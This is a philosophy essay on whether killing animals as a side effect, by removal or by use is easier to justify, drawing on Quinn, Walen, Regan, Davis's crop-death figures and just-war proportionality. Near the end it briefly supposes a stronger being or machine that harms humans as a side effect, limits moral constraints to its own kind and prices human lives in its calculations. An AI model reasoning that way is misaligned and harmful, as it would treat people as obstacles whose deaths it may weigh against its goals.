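Mice killed by a combine harvester are victims of a side effect. The driver expects to hit some but would be happy to hit none. Tank and Thiele say a mouse's death is still a side effect if she sees the mouse and doesn't steer round it because she wants to keep up her speed. They tentatively conclude that producing meat is wrong in most contexts, while the animal deaths caused by producing bread are easier to justify. But they leave out proportion, so their ranking can't show how many mice would matter as much as one steer. They also set aside animal scientist Steven Davis's claim, which critics have disputed on the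 evidence, that a diet with some meat from large grazing animals might kill fewer animals than a vegan one.

### Flooding, ploughing, fencing and digging

The same definitions apply to taking land, where the questions are whether the plan requires something to happen to the animals and whether that thing harms them.

| Practice | What the plan needs from the animals | How they come to harm |
|---|---|---|
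| Flooding a valley | Nothing | Side effect |
| Ploughing wild grassland | Nothing | Side effect |
| Fencing animals out of pasture or away from water | That they stay outside | Removal, if they starve or die of thirst there |
| Poisoning rodents in a crop | That they stop eating it | Removal |
| Clearing dens before building | That they leave the site | Removal, if leaving kills them |

Asking whether the agent would be glad if the animals vanished is not enough here. The company in case A might be glad, because it would avoid protests and the cost of a wildlife survey. But it isn't flooding the valley to get rid of the animals, so their deaths are still a side effect.

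People can easily mistake removing an obstacle for causing a side effect. Suppose a grazier fences off the only waterhole to keep it for his cattle, and the kangaroos outside die of thirst. The fence would be useless if kangaroos could get through it, so he intends to keep them from the water, and that is what kills them, even though he never touches them and may be sorry that they die. Similarly, suppose a contractor strips the grass from a building site two weeks early so that the lizards will leave before the digging starts. The timing makes sense only as a way of driving out the lizards, even though the work looks like ordinary site preparation on paper.

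People also go on killing animals to keep land long after they first clear it. Suppose a farmer ploughs 100 hectares of grassland with 20 animals on each, and all 2,000 die under the plough or from hunger. For the next twenty years, 100 animals a year come in from the surrounding land to eat the crop, and the farmer poisons them. Half of the 4,000 deaths are by removal, but someone who counted only the first year would class every death as a side effect. Real estimates can have the same gap. Finn and Stephens's Australian total, for example, includes the animals on the land when the machines arrive but not those that people kill later to keep it clear.

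Clearing dens raises a problem for Quinn's definition of direct harm. Suppose a builder blocks a fox's den so that she will move elsewhere, and a car kills her as she crosses the road. Fischer and colleagues describe a similar case with people. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing on the way there and will kill him. On Quinn's definition, Jack harms Sam directly, because he needs Sam to leave, and leaving gets Sam killed. Fischer and colleagues think Jack's motives are like those of a bomber who aims at a factory, because Jack only wants Sam out of the room.

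Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the part of the plan that helps the agent, and Jack needs Sam out of the library, not on that particular road. But this requirement may also clear Terror Bomber, who needs the children only to seem dead, so the closeness problem returns. The broader definition seems to fit the fox's case better, since the builder decides to make her leave and knows what lies outside.

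Quinn's definition gives a stranger result for a rescue. Suppose the company in case A catches all 20,000 animals and moves them to another valley, and 2,000 die from the handling. It meant to catch them, and being caught killed them, so by Quinn's definition it harmed those 2,000 directly. If it had let all 20,000 drown, the harm would have been a side effect. Quinn needn't say the rescue is worse overall, because it saves 18,000 lives. But he seems committed to saying that each death from the handling needs more justification than each drowning, even though an animal has a 90% chance of surviving capture and no chance of surviving the flood.

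Jeff McMahan's amended version of the doctrine, in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, handles this better. McMahan asks whether the agent believes that the effect he intends on the victim is enough to cause serious harm or a high probability of it. A one in ten chance of dying is arguably not high, especially when the alternative is drowning. The grazier knows that thirst will kill the kangaroos, so on this test he still harms them directly.

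But McMahan's version may be too strict about pests. He lists factors that can cancel the special objection to direct harm, including the victim's consent, guilt or moral duty. A rat in a granary can't consent, isn't guilty and has no moral duties, so none of these factors could excuse poisoning it. A large enough loss of grain might still outweigh the objection.

### Whose valley is it?

Quinn limited his rule to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. Without that limit, he would have to object to jury duty, which deliberately involves people and restricts their freedom. Under Quinn's rule, if the grazier owns the water, fencing out the kangaroos may violate no right, and then his intentions don't make the act worse. But if the kangaroos have a claim to the water, fencing them out is a wrong that his intention makes more serious.

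McMahan thought this gave intention too small a role. He describes a passer-by who finds a dying accident victim. She could save him at some risk to herself, but she leaves him to die because two of her friends need organ transplants. The victim may have no right to such risky help, yet her conduct seems worse than leaving out of fear of the risk. Similarly, a grazier who fences off his own water so that kangaroos will die and he can sell their hides seems worse than one who is only saving it for his cattle, but Quinn can't say so with the limit in place.

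Other philosophers base the theory on people's moral claims. Walen (2014), in *Transcending the Means Principle*, compares what an agent may do with what the agent could have done if the victim had been absent. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a track where one man is standing. If he weren't there, you could save the five without killing anyone. His claim not to be killed therefore restricts you, and Walen thinks it should be weaker for that reason. Now suppose you can save the five only by pushing a man into the trolley's path. If he weren't there, you couldn't save them at all, so his claim doesn't take away an option you would otherwise have had, and on Walen's view it keeps its full strength.

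This groups removing an obstacle with causing harm as a side effect, whereas Quinn separates them. In cases A and B, the company could have flooded the valley freely if it had been empty, so the animals' claims are weak. Only the animals in case C have strong claims.

Gerhard Øverland reached a similar view in a 2014 article on what he called moral obstacles. As Steinhoff explains it, Øverland imagines a woman who can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower, which will also kill an innocent man standing behind him. The man doesn't threaten or block her, but his presence means that an innocent person will be harmed. Øverland thought it unfair for her to bear all the harm that results from his being there. He would object much more strongly if she shot a man off a scaffold so that his body crushed the attacker, because she couldn't defend herself that way without the man.

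His definition covers only people defending themselves from harm, so it doesn't help a company that wants $100 million. It would fit better if the dam protected a town downstream from floods. Even then, the argument assumes that the animals' presence creates the burden. The animals were living in the valley before anyone planned a dam, and from their side the dam creates the burden. Saying that they are in the town's way assumes that the town would be entitled to flood the valley if it were empty.

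Steinhoff attacks both theories with a different trolley case, which Øverland and Walen had also discussed. The switch that would save the five works only because one man is on the side track. If he were absent, nobody could save the five, so by Walen's original comparison the man's claim is strong, and diverting the trolley is as hard to justify as pushing him. Most people think diverting the trolley is permissible, but Øverland accepted this result. Likewise, if the company's floodgate opened only when a sensor detected movement in the valley, the animals' claims would become strong, though it is hard to see why a faulty gate should make drowning them worse.

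Walen later changed the comparison. In *The Restricting Claims Principle Revisited* (2016), he asks whether the victim's claim concerns something the agent needs to use. The agent's "toolkit" contains the things that are the agent's own or otherwise available to use, but not other people's bodies or property. A claim concerning one of those marks the limit of the agent's freedom and has its full strength.

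For the valley, everything now depends on who has a claim to the land.

| Valley case | Quinn | Walen, 2014 | Walen, 2016, if the valley is the company's | Walen, 2016, if the animals have a claim to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drowning | Side effect, easiest to justify | Weak claims | Weak claims | Strong claims |
| B: poisoning | Removal, harder | Weak claims | Weak claims | Strong claims |
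| C: fur | Use, hardest | Strong claims | Strong claims | Strong claims |

If the animals have a claim to the valley, the company in case A infringes it by flooding the land, even though nobody is targeting them. The company needs their land just as the trapper needs their fur.

Jonathan Quong comes to a similar conclusion for different reasons. He defends the means principle. *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a paper on his 2020 book *The Morality of Defensive Force*, describes it as an especially strict constraint on using people harmfully. In 2009 he used Quinn's distinction to explain why you may kill an innocent person who threatens your life, such as someone falling towards you, but not an innocent bystander. Killing the falling person removes a threat, while killing the bystander uses him. Quong counted using a person's space as a way of using the person, to cover cases in which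 you save yourself by taking the spot where a bystander is standing. If that applied to animals, a company that needs the ground under 20,000 burrows would be using the animals in them.

Steinhoff thinks Walen's new version replaces the word "means" with "tools" and explains nothing. He adds that destroying a person's body or property as a side effect damages her right to pursue her own ends just as much as destroying them on purpose. This is a strong objection if Walen wants to prove that using people is worse than harming them by accident or as a side effect. It is weaker against the idea that ownership matters in disputes over land, where the two sides often disagree about ownership.

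It is harder to say what would give animals a claim to a valley. If a claim rests on being there first, most wild animals have a better claim than any company. If it rests on work, a burrowing animal may have a claim to its burrow but not to the grass around it, though flooding destroys both. If it rests on need, the company could perhaps meet that need by finding the animals another valley, as long as that valley isn't already full. If animals can have no claim to land, the company in case A uses nothing that belongs to them, and its position is as good as Quinn's version makes it.

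Each answer has awkward results. If animals have a claim to everywhere they live, almost every road, field and house infringes one. So does a resident glider that drives a newcomer out of its patch, unless only moral agents can infringe claims. If only legal title counts, the same reasoning applies to people who lack it. Suppose 200 people have lived in the valley for generations without deeds, and the company holds the legal title. By the toolkit comparison, their claims not to drown would be weaker than those of 200 people with deeds, which is absurd.

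Walen could reply that people have a claim to the place where they live whether or not they have papers. That seems right, and the most natural explanation is that they live there and depend on it. But the same is true of the animals, and many of them are less likely than the people to survive anywhere else.

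## Whether a rule against intended harm covers animals

The reservoir company might defend itself by saying that it only let the valley's animals drown and never set out to kill them. That helps only if setting out to kill them would have been a special wrong. Most of us think it would be when the victims are people, because we accept a constraint, a moral rule against treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would produce more good overall. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Because the rule singles out intended killing, killing as a side effect can be easier to justify.

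With animals, the company faces a dilemma. If people may kill or use animals whenever the total good is great enough, then poisoning 20,000 of them (case B) is no worse than drowning them as a side effect (case A), so long as the results are equal. If people may not treat animals that way, the drowning is the lesser wrong, but the company still needs a good reason for it. The managers would also have to reconsider fur, most meat and probably mousetraps, since someone who eats pork without qualms can't easily defend displacing a glider on the ground that the harm was only a side effect.

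### Nozick's formula

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick called the view that leaves animals outside the rule "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Utilitarians judge acts by the total happiness they produce. Kantians follow Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. As quoted in *Three and a half ways to a hybrid view in animal ethics* (Killoren and Streiffer 2022), the view requires people to "maximize the total happiness of all living beings" but to respect strict limits on what they do to humans. They may sacrifice an animal to benefit people or other animals only if the benefit is greater than the loss. Nozick described this view without accepting it.

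The formula does not permit everything done to animals. All four valley cases must pass the same test of total benefits and harms, including the animals' suffering and lost lives. But the purpose of the killing does not itself affect the total, so in case D even the manager's pleasure in killing animals he hates counts as a small benefit. A utilitarian can answer that hatred usually leads to further harm, but anyone who finds it absurd to count the pleasure at all has some reason to doubt that totals are all that matters, even for animals.

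Killoren and Streiffer call any theory of this kind a hybrid view. It protects some beings with constraints and not others, on the grounds that they differ in moral standing. Some utilitarians give similar advice for different reasons. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* argues that there are good practical reasons to follow strict rules, but that many of these reasons apply only in human society. For example, people would avoid hospitals if surgeons killed patients for their organs, but possums can't learn of a policy and change their plans. On this account, aiming at a person's death is worse only because of its consequences, so in principle the company's drowning people as a side effect would be no less bad than drowning them intentionally, as with animals.

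What could justify putting people and animals in different classes? Killoren and Streiffer examine the following grounds:

- ordinary judgements about particular cases;
- the idea that the autonomy of some beings, but not of others, is valuable in itself;
- the idea that only some beings are capable of what they call deep commitments;
- the different relationships that people have with each other and with animals, which may support something close to a hybrid view.

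They find weaknesses in all of these and leave open whether any hybrid view is defensible. They take the hybrid view seriously because so much of what people do seems to rest on it. Few would accept breeding humans for slaughter even if the benefits outweighed the harms, but many people defend some animal farming on the grounds that its benefits outweigh its harms.

If autonomy is the only thing that brings a being under the rule, the rule need not separate humans from other species, since a newborn baby has very little autonomy and some apes may have more. Killing a baby on purpose would then be no worse than killing it as a side effect, which almost nobody believes. If being human is enough, the rule protects the baby, but it is harder to explain why species should matter so much.

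Other philosophers think Kant was wrong to exclude animals from moral protection. Harvard Medical School's *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* uses Kantian ideas to argue that harmful experiments on animals are wrong, although Kant thought people could use animals as they pleased.

### Regan's two rules

Tom Regan applied the rule to many animals. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he argued that any being who is the "subject of a life", with desires, memories and a welfare of its own, has a right to respectful treatment, which nobody may override simply because others would gain more in total. He was confident that normal mammals have this right from the age of one. Few wild mice live that long, but he thought unclear cases should get the benefit of the doubt.

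Regan offered two rules for situations in which every option harms someone innocent. Under the miniride principle, if the harms are comparable, one should override the rights of the few rather than the many. Under the worse-off principle, if the few would suffer a much graver harm than any of the many, one should spare the few, however numerous the others are.

These rules weigh against the company in case A. Flooding the valley would kill the animals, while leaving it dry would lose the shareholders money. The worse-off principle therefore favors the animals, however many shareholders there are.

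The case would be different if the dam saved people downstream from drowning. Regan imagined four humans and a dog in a lifeboat with room for only four. He thought the dog should go overboard, because death was a far greater loss to a normal person than to a dog, and he said the same of a million dogs. As Lamey (2007) recounts in *Food Fight! Davis vs. Regan on the ethics of eating beef*, Peter Singer asked how this fitted with Regan's total ban on animal experiments, some of which aim to cure fatal diseases. A possible answer is that the dog is removed because it takes up a place, while the laboratory animal is put to use. Regan's theory would then depend heavily on the distinction between removal and use, and it would give the valley's animals little protection against a dam that saved even one human life.

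Killoren and Streiffer point out that Regan's own view was partly hybrid, since he allowed that utilitarianism might be right for animals that can feel but aren't subjects of a life. The dilemma then applies to those animals instead of to mammals.

### Mice in the wheat

Regan thought his theory required people to give up meat, but in 2003 the animal scientist Steven Davis argued that it might require them to eat beef. Growing crops kills mice, rats and ground-nesting birds, and if a mouse's death is as bad as a cow's, people should choose the diet that kills the fewest animals. Davis relied on what Regan had called the "minimize harm principle", which requires the option with "the least total sum of harm" (quoted in Taylor 2019). Regan had raised that principle in order to reject it. Davis's challenge still stands despite this misreading, because Regan's own miniride principle also favours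 killing fewer when the harms are comparable.

Davis took his figures from two studies. In English wheat and barley fields, the number of wood mice fell from 25 per hectare before harvest to 5 afterwards, and the researchers put the death rate at 52%. In Hawaiian sugarcane, 77% of the rats died. Davis settled on a death rate of 60%, which gives 15 deaths per hectare a year. He had no measurements for pasture and assumed half as many deaths, 7.5, because farmers drive machines over it less often.

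If all 120 million hectares of American cropland grew food for vegans, farming would kill 1.8 billion animals a year, at 15 deaths per hectare. If half of that land became pasture for grass-fed cattle, the total would be 1.35 billion, or 1.424 billion including the cattle.

Matheny (2003), in *Least Harm*, objected that Davis had compared totals without considering how many people each system would feed. Pasture produces much less food per hectare. In the recalculation Lamey reports, a hectare of soy and corn yields 1,000 kilograms of protein a year, while producing the same amount takes 2.6 hectares of grazing for dairy cows or 10 for beef cattle. An adult needs about 20 kilograms of protein a year.

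| Source of 20 kg of protein | Land needed (hectares) | Davis's deaths per hectare | Field animals killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soy and corn | 0.02 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Milk from grass-fed cows | 0.052 | 7.5 | 0.39 |
| Grass-fed beef | 0.2 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

So on Davis's own death rates, beef kills five times as many field animals as soy and corn. For beef to do no worse, pasture could kill no more than 1.5 animals per hectare, a tenth of the rate Davis gave for crops. Lamey thought this a powerful objection, though he noted that it leaves open what to do with land too poor for crops.

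Lamey also re-examined the study of wheat and barley. The researchers had put radio collars on 33 mice, and the combine harvester killed one. In the following week, 17 of the other 32 disappeared. The harvest had removed their cover, and tawny owls and weasels were hunting them in the stubble. If only the mouse killed by the combine is counted, the death rate is 3%, or 0.75 per hectare. At that rate, the plant-growing half of Davis's system would kill 45 million field animals a year, fewer than the 74 million cattle he allowed for.

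Eleven years later Lamey returned to the numbers with the philosopher Bob Fischer in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (Fischer and Lamey 2018), which showed how easily an estimate can change. They first averaged Davis's 15 with a figure of 100 from the Australian scientist Michael Archer, who had argued in *Ordering the vegetarian meal*, an article for The Conversation, that a vegetarian diet might be the worst choice for animals. The average implies 7.3 billion deaths a year on American cropland, not far short of the roughly 9 billion chickens slaughtered in the United States each year.

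Fischer and Lamey then questioned the estimate. They could find only three studies that documented deaths from farm machinery, with at most 31 dead animals between them. Seventeen of those were Hawaiian rats, which died in a kind of sugarcane harvest that no longer exists. In Argentina, the number of grass mice in harvested fields fell mostly because mice moved to the field edges. On the other hand, Davis had counted only one species and one pass of the machines, although farmers also plough, plant and spray. Fischer and Lamey suggested roughly one death per hectare, or 127.5 million a year, if deaths from predators don't count. They thought this figure could be wrong by half.

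Part of that figure looks too low. Archer's 100 came from Australian mouse plagues, in which farmers face at least 500 mice per hectare and poison about 80% of them. He assumed that every field had a plague every four years. Fischer and Lamey replied that plagues affect only 100,000 to 500,000 of the roughly 22 million hectares sown each year, and cut his rate to 1.27 deaths per hectare. But 400 poisoned mice on each affected hectare averages about 2 to 9 per hectare across all the grain land. Averaging that with Davis's corrected 0.75 gives 1.3 to 5. Fischer and Lamey say that if the true figure were even five, some arguments against veganism might still have promise.

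The count also depends on which animals matter. Cropland may hold 200 million insects per hectare. Fischer and Lamey supposed that one in a hundred belongs to a species that might be able to feel, that each such species has a one in ten chance of feeling, and that pesticides kill a tenth of the insects. Those assumptions add 20,000 expected deaths per hectare, which would far exceed the mouse deaths under debate. Anyone who accepts Nozick's formula has to take these deaths into account, because on that view the total decides the matter.

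### Killed by a machine, an owl or a poison

Lamey's deeper objection was that Davis treated unintended deaths and deliberate killings as equivalent. "Dead is dead," Davis wrote of the slaughtered cow and the mouse under the harvester. Lamey replied that utilitarians may think so, but Regan was not a utilitarian. The law distinguishes manslaughter from murder, and everyone sees a difference between hitting an animal on the highway and deliberately backing over it. Lamey argued that if animals have rights, the same difference should apply to a mouse. Cattle farming also kills people unintentionally, through infected water, accidents and dangerous slaughterhouse work. If unintended deaths are as bad as killings, Davis would have to treat those deaths as killings too.

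This is a fair reply to Davis, but the comparison with a road accident is too generous to the farmer. A driver who hits a fox didn't expect to, while the farmer on the combine foresees that mice will die. Lamey therefore needed the doctrine of double effect, which *The Dinner of Double Effect* (2019), a chapter of his book *Duty and the Beast*, takes up. He acknowledged that the justifications for the most sophisticated modern versions of the doctrine exclude victims who aren't persons. Quinn's, for instance, appeals to a person's standing to decide what purposes he serves, a decision a mouse can hardly make. Lamey proposed a version for animals that can feel but aren't persons. If it holds up, a diet that depends on killing animals deliberately could be wrong even if it killed fewer of them.

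Even so, some deaths in wheat fields are intended. Australian farmers poison plague mice to get rid of them. A rule against intentionally killing animals would condemn this as well as the slaughter of a steer, unless killing animals because they are in the way is much easier to justify than killing them to use them. A vegan who relies on such a rule to reject beef therefore has to address bread from poisoned fields. Part of the answer is that the poison isn't only for bread. Fischer and Lamey note that plague mice also invade pastures, hay stores and poultry sheds.

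The mice that the owls took are harder to classify. Regan held that predators aren't moral agents and so violate nobody's rights, and Lamey at first concluded that these deaths shouldn't count against crops. He was less sure in his later work with Fischer. People may have no duty to save a gazelle from a lion, but they did nothing to put the gazelle at risk, whereas the harvest removed the cover that protected the mice. The later view seems right, since someone who pushes a man into a lion's enclosure is responsible if the lion kills him. Some farmers also welcome the owls because they save grain, which makes these deaths more like removal. The same responsibility extends to the animals that predators kill on cleared bushland.

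### What people say when asked

Philosophers have often assumed that Nozick's formula matches ordinary opinion. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, which reports ten studies with 4,662 participants, nearly all Americans recruited online.

In the first study, 905 people read that a virus was about to kill 100 beings. The only way to save them was to find a vaccine by infecting 10 healthy ones, who would die. Each participant read about one species and rated the plan from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). They also gave the smallest number of lives saved that would justify killing the 10, or said that no number would.

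| Species | Average rating | Said it was never right | Median number that must be saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

The gap between humans and each animal ranged from 0.81 to 1.13 standard deviations, which psychologists count as large. But the ratings for animals were close to the middle of the scale. Caviola and colleagues argued that these ratings would be much nearer 7 if people were simply utilitarian about animals. They concluded that most people apply a constraint to animals, and that it is weaker for species they value less.

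The second study, with 400 people, is closer to the difference between cases A and B. It compared two versions of the runaway trolley case, flipping a switch to divert the trolley towards one victim and pushing that victim into its path. For humans, the average rating fell from 4.19 for the switch to 2.86 for the push. For zebras, it fell from 5.03 to 3.95, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. So people seem to rate harm lower when it is used as a means, almost as much for a zebra as for a person. But pushing is also more violent and personal than flipping a switch, and the study couldn't separate the effect of that from the effect of using the victim's body.

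The researchers also tested whether these answers carry over into behaviour. They told 200 people on the Oxford University campus about a painful experiment planned on 50 piglets or 50 infants to develop a medicine for thousands of others like them. An invented campaign group opposed the experiment. When the subjects were infants, 38% of participants wrote arguments for the campaign, compared with 19% when the subjects were piglets. Participants gave the campaign an average of 52 pence of a £3 payment for infants and 21 pence for piglets.

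Species itself seems to explain part of the gap. Participants were more willing to sacrifice chimpanzees than severely impaired humans, by 0.50 standard deviations, even though they rated those humans as less intelligent than the chimpanzees. They were also more willing to sacrifice puppies than patients in a permanent vegetative state who could feel nothing, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they said harming the puppies would be worse.

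Killoren and Streiffer doubt that the results rule out a hybrid view. Someone can think it right on balance to kill 10 pigs to save 100 without calling it "absolutely morally right", since the deaths are still a strong reason against it. Some participants may also have answered cautiously for utilitarian reasons, such as doubt that the vaccine would work. The averages also combine the answers of several groups, including a sizeable minority who said that killing 10 of any species is never right. In a later review, *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) still argued that people apply constraints to animals, though much weaker ones than those protecting humans.

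If they are right, ordinary opinion falls between the two sides of the dilemma, and the discount for side effects should be smaller for animals than for people. The answers give a rough idea of how much smaller. On average, participants who named a number wanted 201 humans saved to justify killing 10, and 51 pigs saved to justify killing 10 pigs. That is about twenty lives for each person killed on purpose and five for each pig. Even if a side-effect death needed only one life saved to justify it, the discount for pigs would be at most a quarter of the discount for people.

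These figures come from people choosing between lives, whereas in the valley the gain is money. The question in the ten studies closest to the valley case was whether it is acceptable to kill because of a strong personal preference for doing so. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average was 1.56 for killing a human, 3.16 for killing a pig and 4.95 for destroying a chair.

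### When the stronger party is the judge

The dilemma arises whenever a stronger being harms a weaker one, animal or not, and wants it to count in its favor that it meant no harm. For this to count, the stronger being has to accept that it may not simply use the weaker one or clear it away. Otherwise, it can still try to show that the gains outweighed the losses, but it has to count the weaker one's losses in full. A merely indifferent agent neither accepts that limit nor counts those losses in full.

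In Hawking's example, an engineer lets the water behind a dam cover an anthill. He would presumably also have poisoned the ants if they had been undermining the dam. If anything excuses him, it is that ants matter very little, and the fact that their deaths are a side effect adds almost nothing. The example therefore can't show that a machine would do less wrong by killing people as a side effect than by killing them deliberately, because the rule against intended harm covers people and, on most views, doesn't cover ants.

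A stronger being might dispute that, and whether it would be right depends on the basis for the rule. If the rule covers anyone with autonomy, it covers people, even when a more capable being exists. The participants' answers about puppies and unconscious patients suggest many people feel that species is what counts. If it is, humans have limited the rule to their own species, and a stronger being that reasoned the same way would limit it to its own.

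## What is owed to those harmed as a side effect

Even if the company in case A doesn't intend the animals to drown, that is only part of its defence. The doctrine of double effect also requires proportionality, meaning that the reservoir must be worth the deaths. Plausible modern versions add necessity, meaning that the company has no less harmful way of getting the water, and due care, meaning that it goes to some trouble and expense to save the animals it can. A company that meets all these conditions may still owe the survivors something.

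The traditional wording gives little help here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find the proportionality condition vague and argue that the doctrine adds nothing to a proper explanation of why a particular harm is acceptable. Catholic moralists have tried to be more precise by asking how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how closely it follows, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. But the drownings in case A are certain, depend wholly on the flooding and follow it directly. The remaining questions are how bad an animal's death is and how strong the obligation to prevent it is, and those are the points in dispute.

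### Worth it compared with what?

Proportionality and necessity are easy to confuse. Both belong to just-war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight. Milburn and Van Goozen (2021) extend the theory to animals in *Counting animals in war*. They explain that proportionality compares an action with doing nothing, while necessity compares it with other ways of reaching the same goal.

An action can therefore pass one test and fail the other. The $100 million may justify the deaths if the only alternative is no reservoir, but flooding the valley is unnecessary if a disused quarry nearby would hold the same water. If the company instead wanted to flood the valley for a weekend boat race and no other site would do, the flooding would be necessary for the race, but the harm would be far out of proportion to the benefit.

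The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whose view Milburn and Van Goozen report, holds that when weighing a war's effects, every bad effect counts, but good effects count only if they come from averting the harms that justified the war. A boost to the economy, for example, doesn't count. This limit on good effects fits a dam less well, since people do build dams for the sake of the economy. But the bad effects of a dam should still all count, so a company that lists every benefit of its reservoir can't leave the drowned animals out of the harms.

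Milburn and Van Goozen argue for including animals by starting from human victims. Soldiers must limit the side-effect harm they do to civilians, including people with severe cognitive impairments, who Milburn and Van Goozen think have a weaker interest in continued life than most adults. If that weaker interest still counts, an animal's interest can't be ignored just because it is weak. They also imagine a worker at a remote station who is about to get a painful but harmless electric shock. An engineer can prevent it only by diverting the current through a flooded field, where it will kill a herd of wild horses. Almost anyone would call that disproportionate, even though the engineer doesn't want to hurt the horses. Someone who thinks species matters in itself can accept this and still give the horses much less weight than people.

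### Accepting costs to spare others

In 1977 the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that soldiers who expect to kill civilians must avoid aiming at them and also try to reduce the deaths, accepting some risk to themselves.

Walzer took one example from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War. Richards and a comrade were clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. At one cellar they shouted down twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been sheltering there for days. Shouting was dangerous, because any Germans below could have come out firing. The ordinary doctrine of double effect would have let Richards keep quiet, since many cellars did hold soldiers and killing civilians would not have served his purpose. Walzer thought Richards still owed the family a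 warning.

Walzer's other case is the heavy water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which the Allies wanted to destroy in 1943 to slow German work on an atomic bomb. British and Norwegian officials sent commandos instead of bombers because commandos were less likely to hurt civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 men died. The second succeeded without casualties. When the Germans restarted production, American planes bombed the plant and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. Walzer set the limit on the risk soldiers must accept roughly at the point where more risk would wreck an operation or make losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

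The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued that soldiers fighting in Gaza need take no risk beyond what the mission requires. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, answered that they also claimed to uphold proportionality, which will sometimes rule out the attack that is safest for the soldiers, so they too had to accept some extra risk to soldiers. Walzer conceded that "some risk" gives officers no precise guidance, but thought it would be presumptuous for philosophers in their offices to offer more.

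The company risks only money, so it can accept costs more easily than Richards could. But Walzer's argument rests on the rights of civilians, and many people doubt that animals have rights. For those who think they do, the customary rules of war suggest what due care involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, armies must take all feasible precautions, warn civilians if circumstances allow, and move civilians under their control away from targets. Animals can't heed a warning, so in the valley these duties amount to moving the animals or putting the water somewhere else.

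### The price of sparing an animal

Suppose the company could clear the valley in stages so that animals have time to leave, which would cost $1 million and save 10,000 of them. It could instead use the disused quarry, which would cost an extra $3 million and save all 20,000.

| What the company does | Extra cost | Animals saved | Cost per animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods the valley at once | $0 | 0 | – |
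| Clears it in stages | $1 million | 10,000 | $100 |
| Uses the quarry | $3 million | 20,000 | $150 |
| Chooses the quarry over staged clearing | $2 million more | 10,000 more | $200 |

The average cost of $150 per animal is misleading. A company that valued each animal at $170 might think the quarry a good buy, but staged clearing would already have saved half the animals for $100 each. The company would then be spending $2 million to save the rest, which it values at $1.7 million.

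A strict reading of necessity requires the company to use the quarry, because the quarry holds the same water and kills nothing. But it would still require this if the quarry cost $60 million. Defenders avoid that result by asking only for feasible alternatives, though someone then has to decide what price is feasible. Proportionality might not require the company to spend anything. Due care requires it to spend something, but the doctrine doesn't settle whether it owes $1 million or $3 million.

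The figure for staged clearing also assumes that the animals have somewhere to go. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, the political philosopher says that people who take over wild land push its animals onto the territory of others, "creating chains of conflict". If half of the animals that leave the valley die in the neighbouring bush, staged clearing saves 5,000 animals at $200 each. The quarry costs $150 each, so a company willing to pay for staged clearing should then pay for the quarry instead.

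### How much each animal counts

Milburn and Van Goozen show how an army might use a numerical value for an animal's life. In their example, a military plans to poison 500 metres of river, which will kill all 100 fish in that stretch and 30 of the 50 grazing mammals that drink from it. If a fish's death is 0.01 times as bad as a person's, and a mammal's 0.1 times, the poisoning is as bad as four human deaths. Officers in the field would only need to remember that poisoning 500 metres of river counts as four human deaths. Milburn and Van Goozen stress that they made up the weights, and want ethologists and others to help set real ones.

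On one view, animals' deaths matter less because most people have plans, look forward to the future and are more closely connected to their later selves than animals are. On this view, there is no such reason to discount pain, so the same amount of suffering counts equally in a person and a possum.

We can work out what the company should do by assigning a weight to the valley's animals. Suppose a human death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The results below leave out suffering.

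| An animal's death, compared with a person's | In money | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1/200,000 | $50 | Flood the valley at once |
| 1/80,000 | $125 | Clear it in stages |
| 1/10,000 | $1,000 | Use the quarry |
| 1/1,000 | $10,000 | Use the quarry, or build nothing if there is no quarry |

The company should pay for the quarry if an animal's death counts for more than 1/50,000 of a person's. If it couldn't save any animals, it should give up the reservoir only if each death counted for more than 1/2,000 of a person's, 25 times as much. So people who think animals matter very little can accept the dam and still object if the company won't spend $3 million on the quarry. Those who accept Tom Regan's worse-off principle would refuse to set any price. The same calculation would apply to a machine deciding what to spend on sparing people, though each victim would then count for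 far more.

In war, the result can be just as sensitive to the weight given to animals. In another of Milburn and Van Goozen's cases, a military must protect an island's coast with either fortifications or clearly marked mines. The fortifications would cut penguins off from the sea, and many would starve or drown. The mines would spare the penguins, which are too light to set them off, but might kill a person. Milburn and Van Goozen favour the mines if enough penguins would die. Suppose the mines carry a 10% chance of killing one person. If a penguin counts for 1/100 of a person, the deaths of more than ten penguins would justify the mines. If it counts for 1/10,000, it would take more than a thousand. Many people who would be appalled by the first answer might accept the second.

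### One accident or a yearly toll

Due care also depends on how often the harm happens. One builder who unknowingly digs up a hibernating colony has had an accident. But a firm that builds on 100 sites a year, with checks that miss one colony of 40 animals in every 20 sites, kills about 200 animals a year. Head office can't truthfully say that it didn't expect these deaths, even if no foreman expected to find animals on his own site. If a better check costs $200 per site and finds every colony, the firm can save those animals for $100 each.

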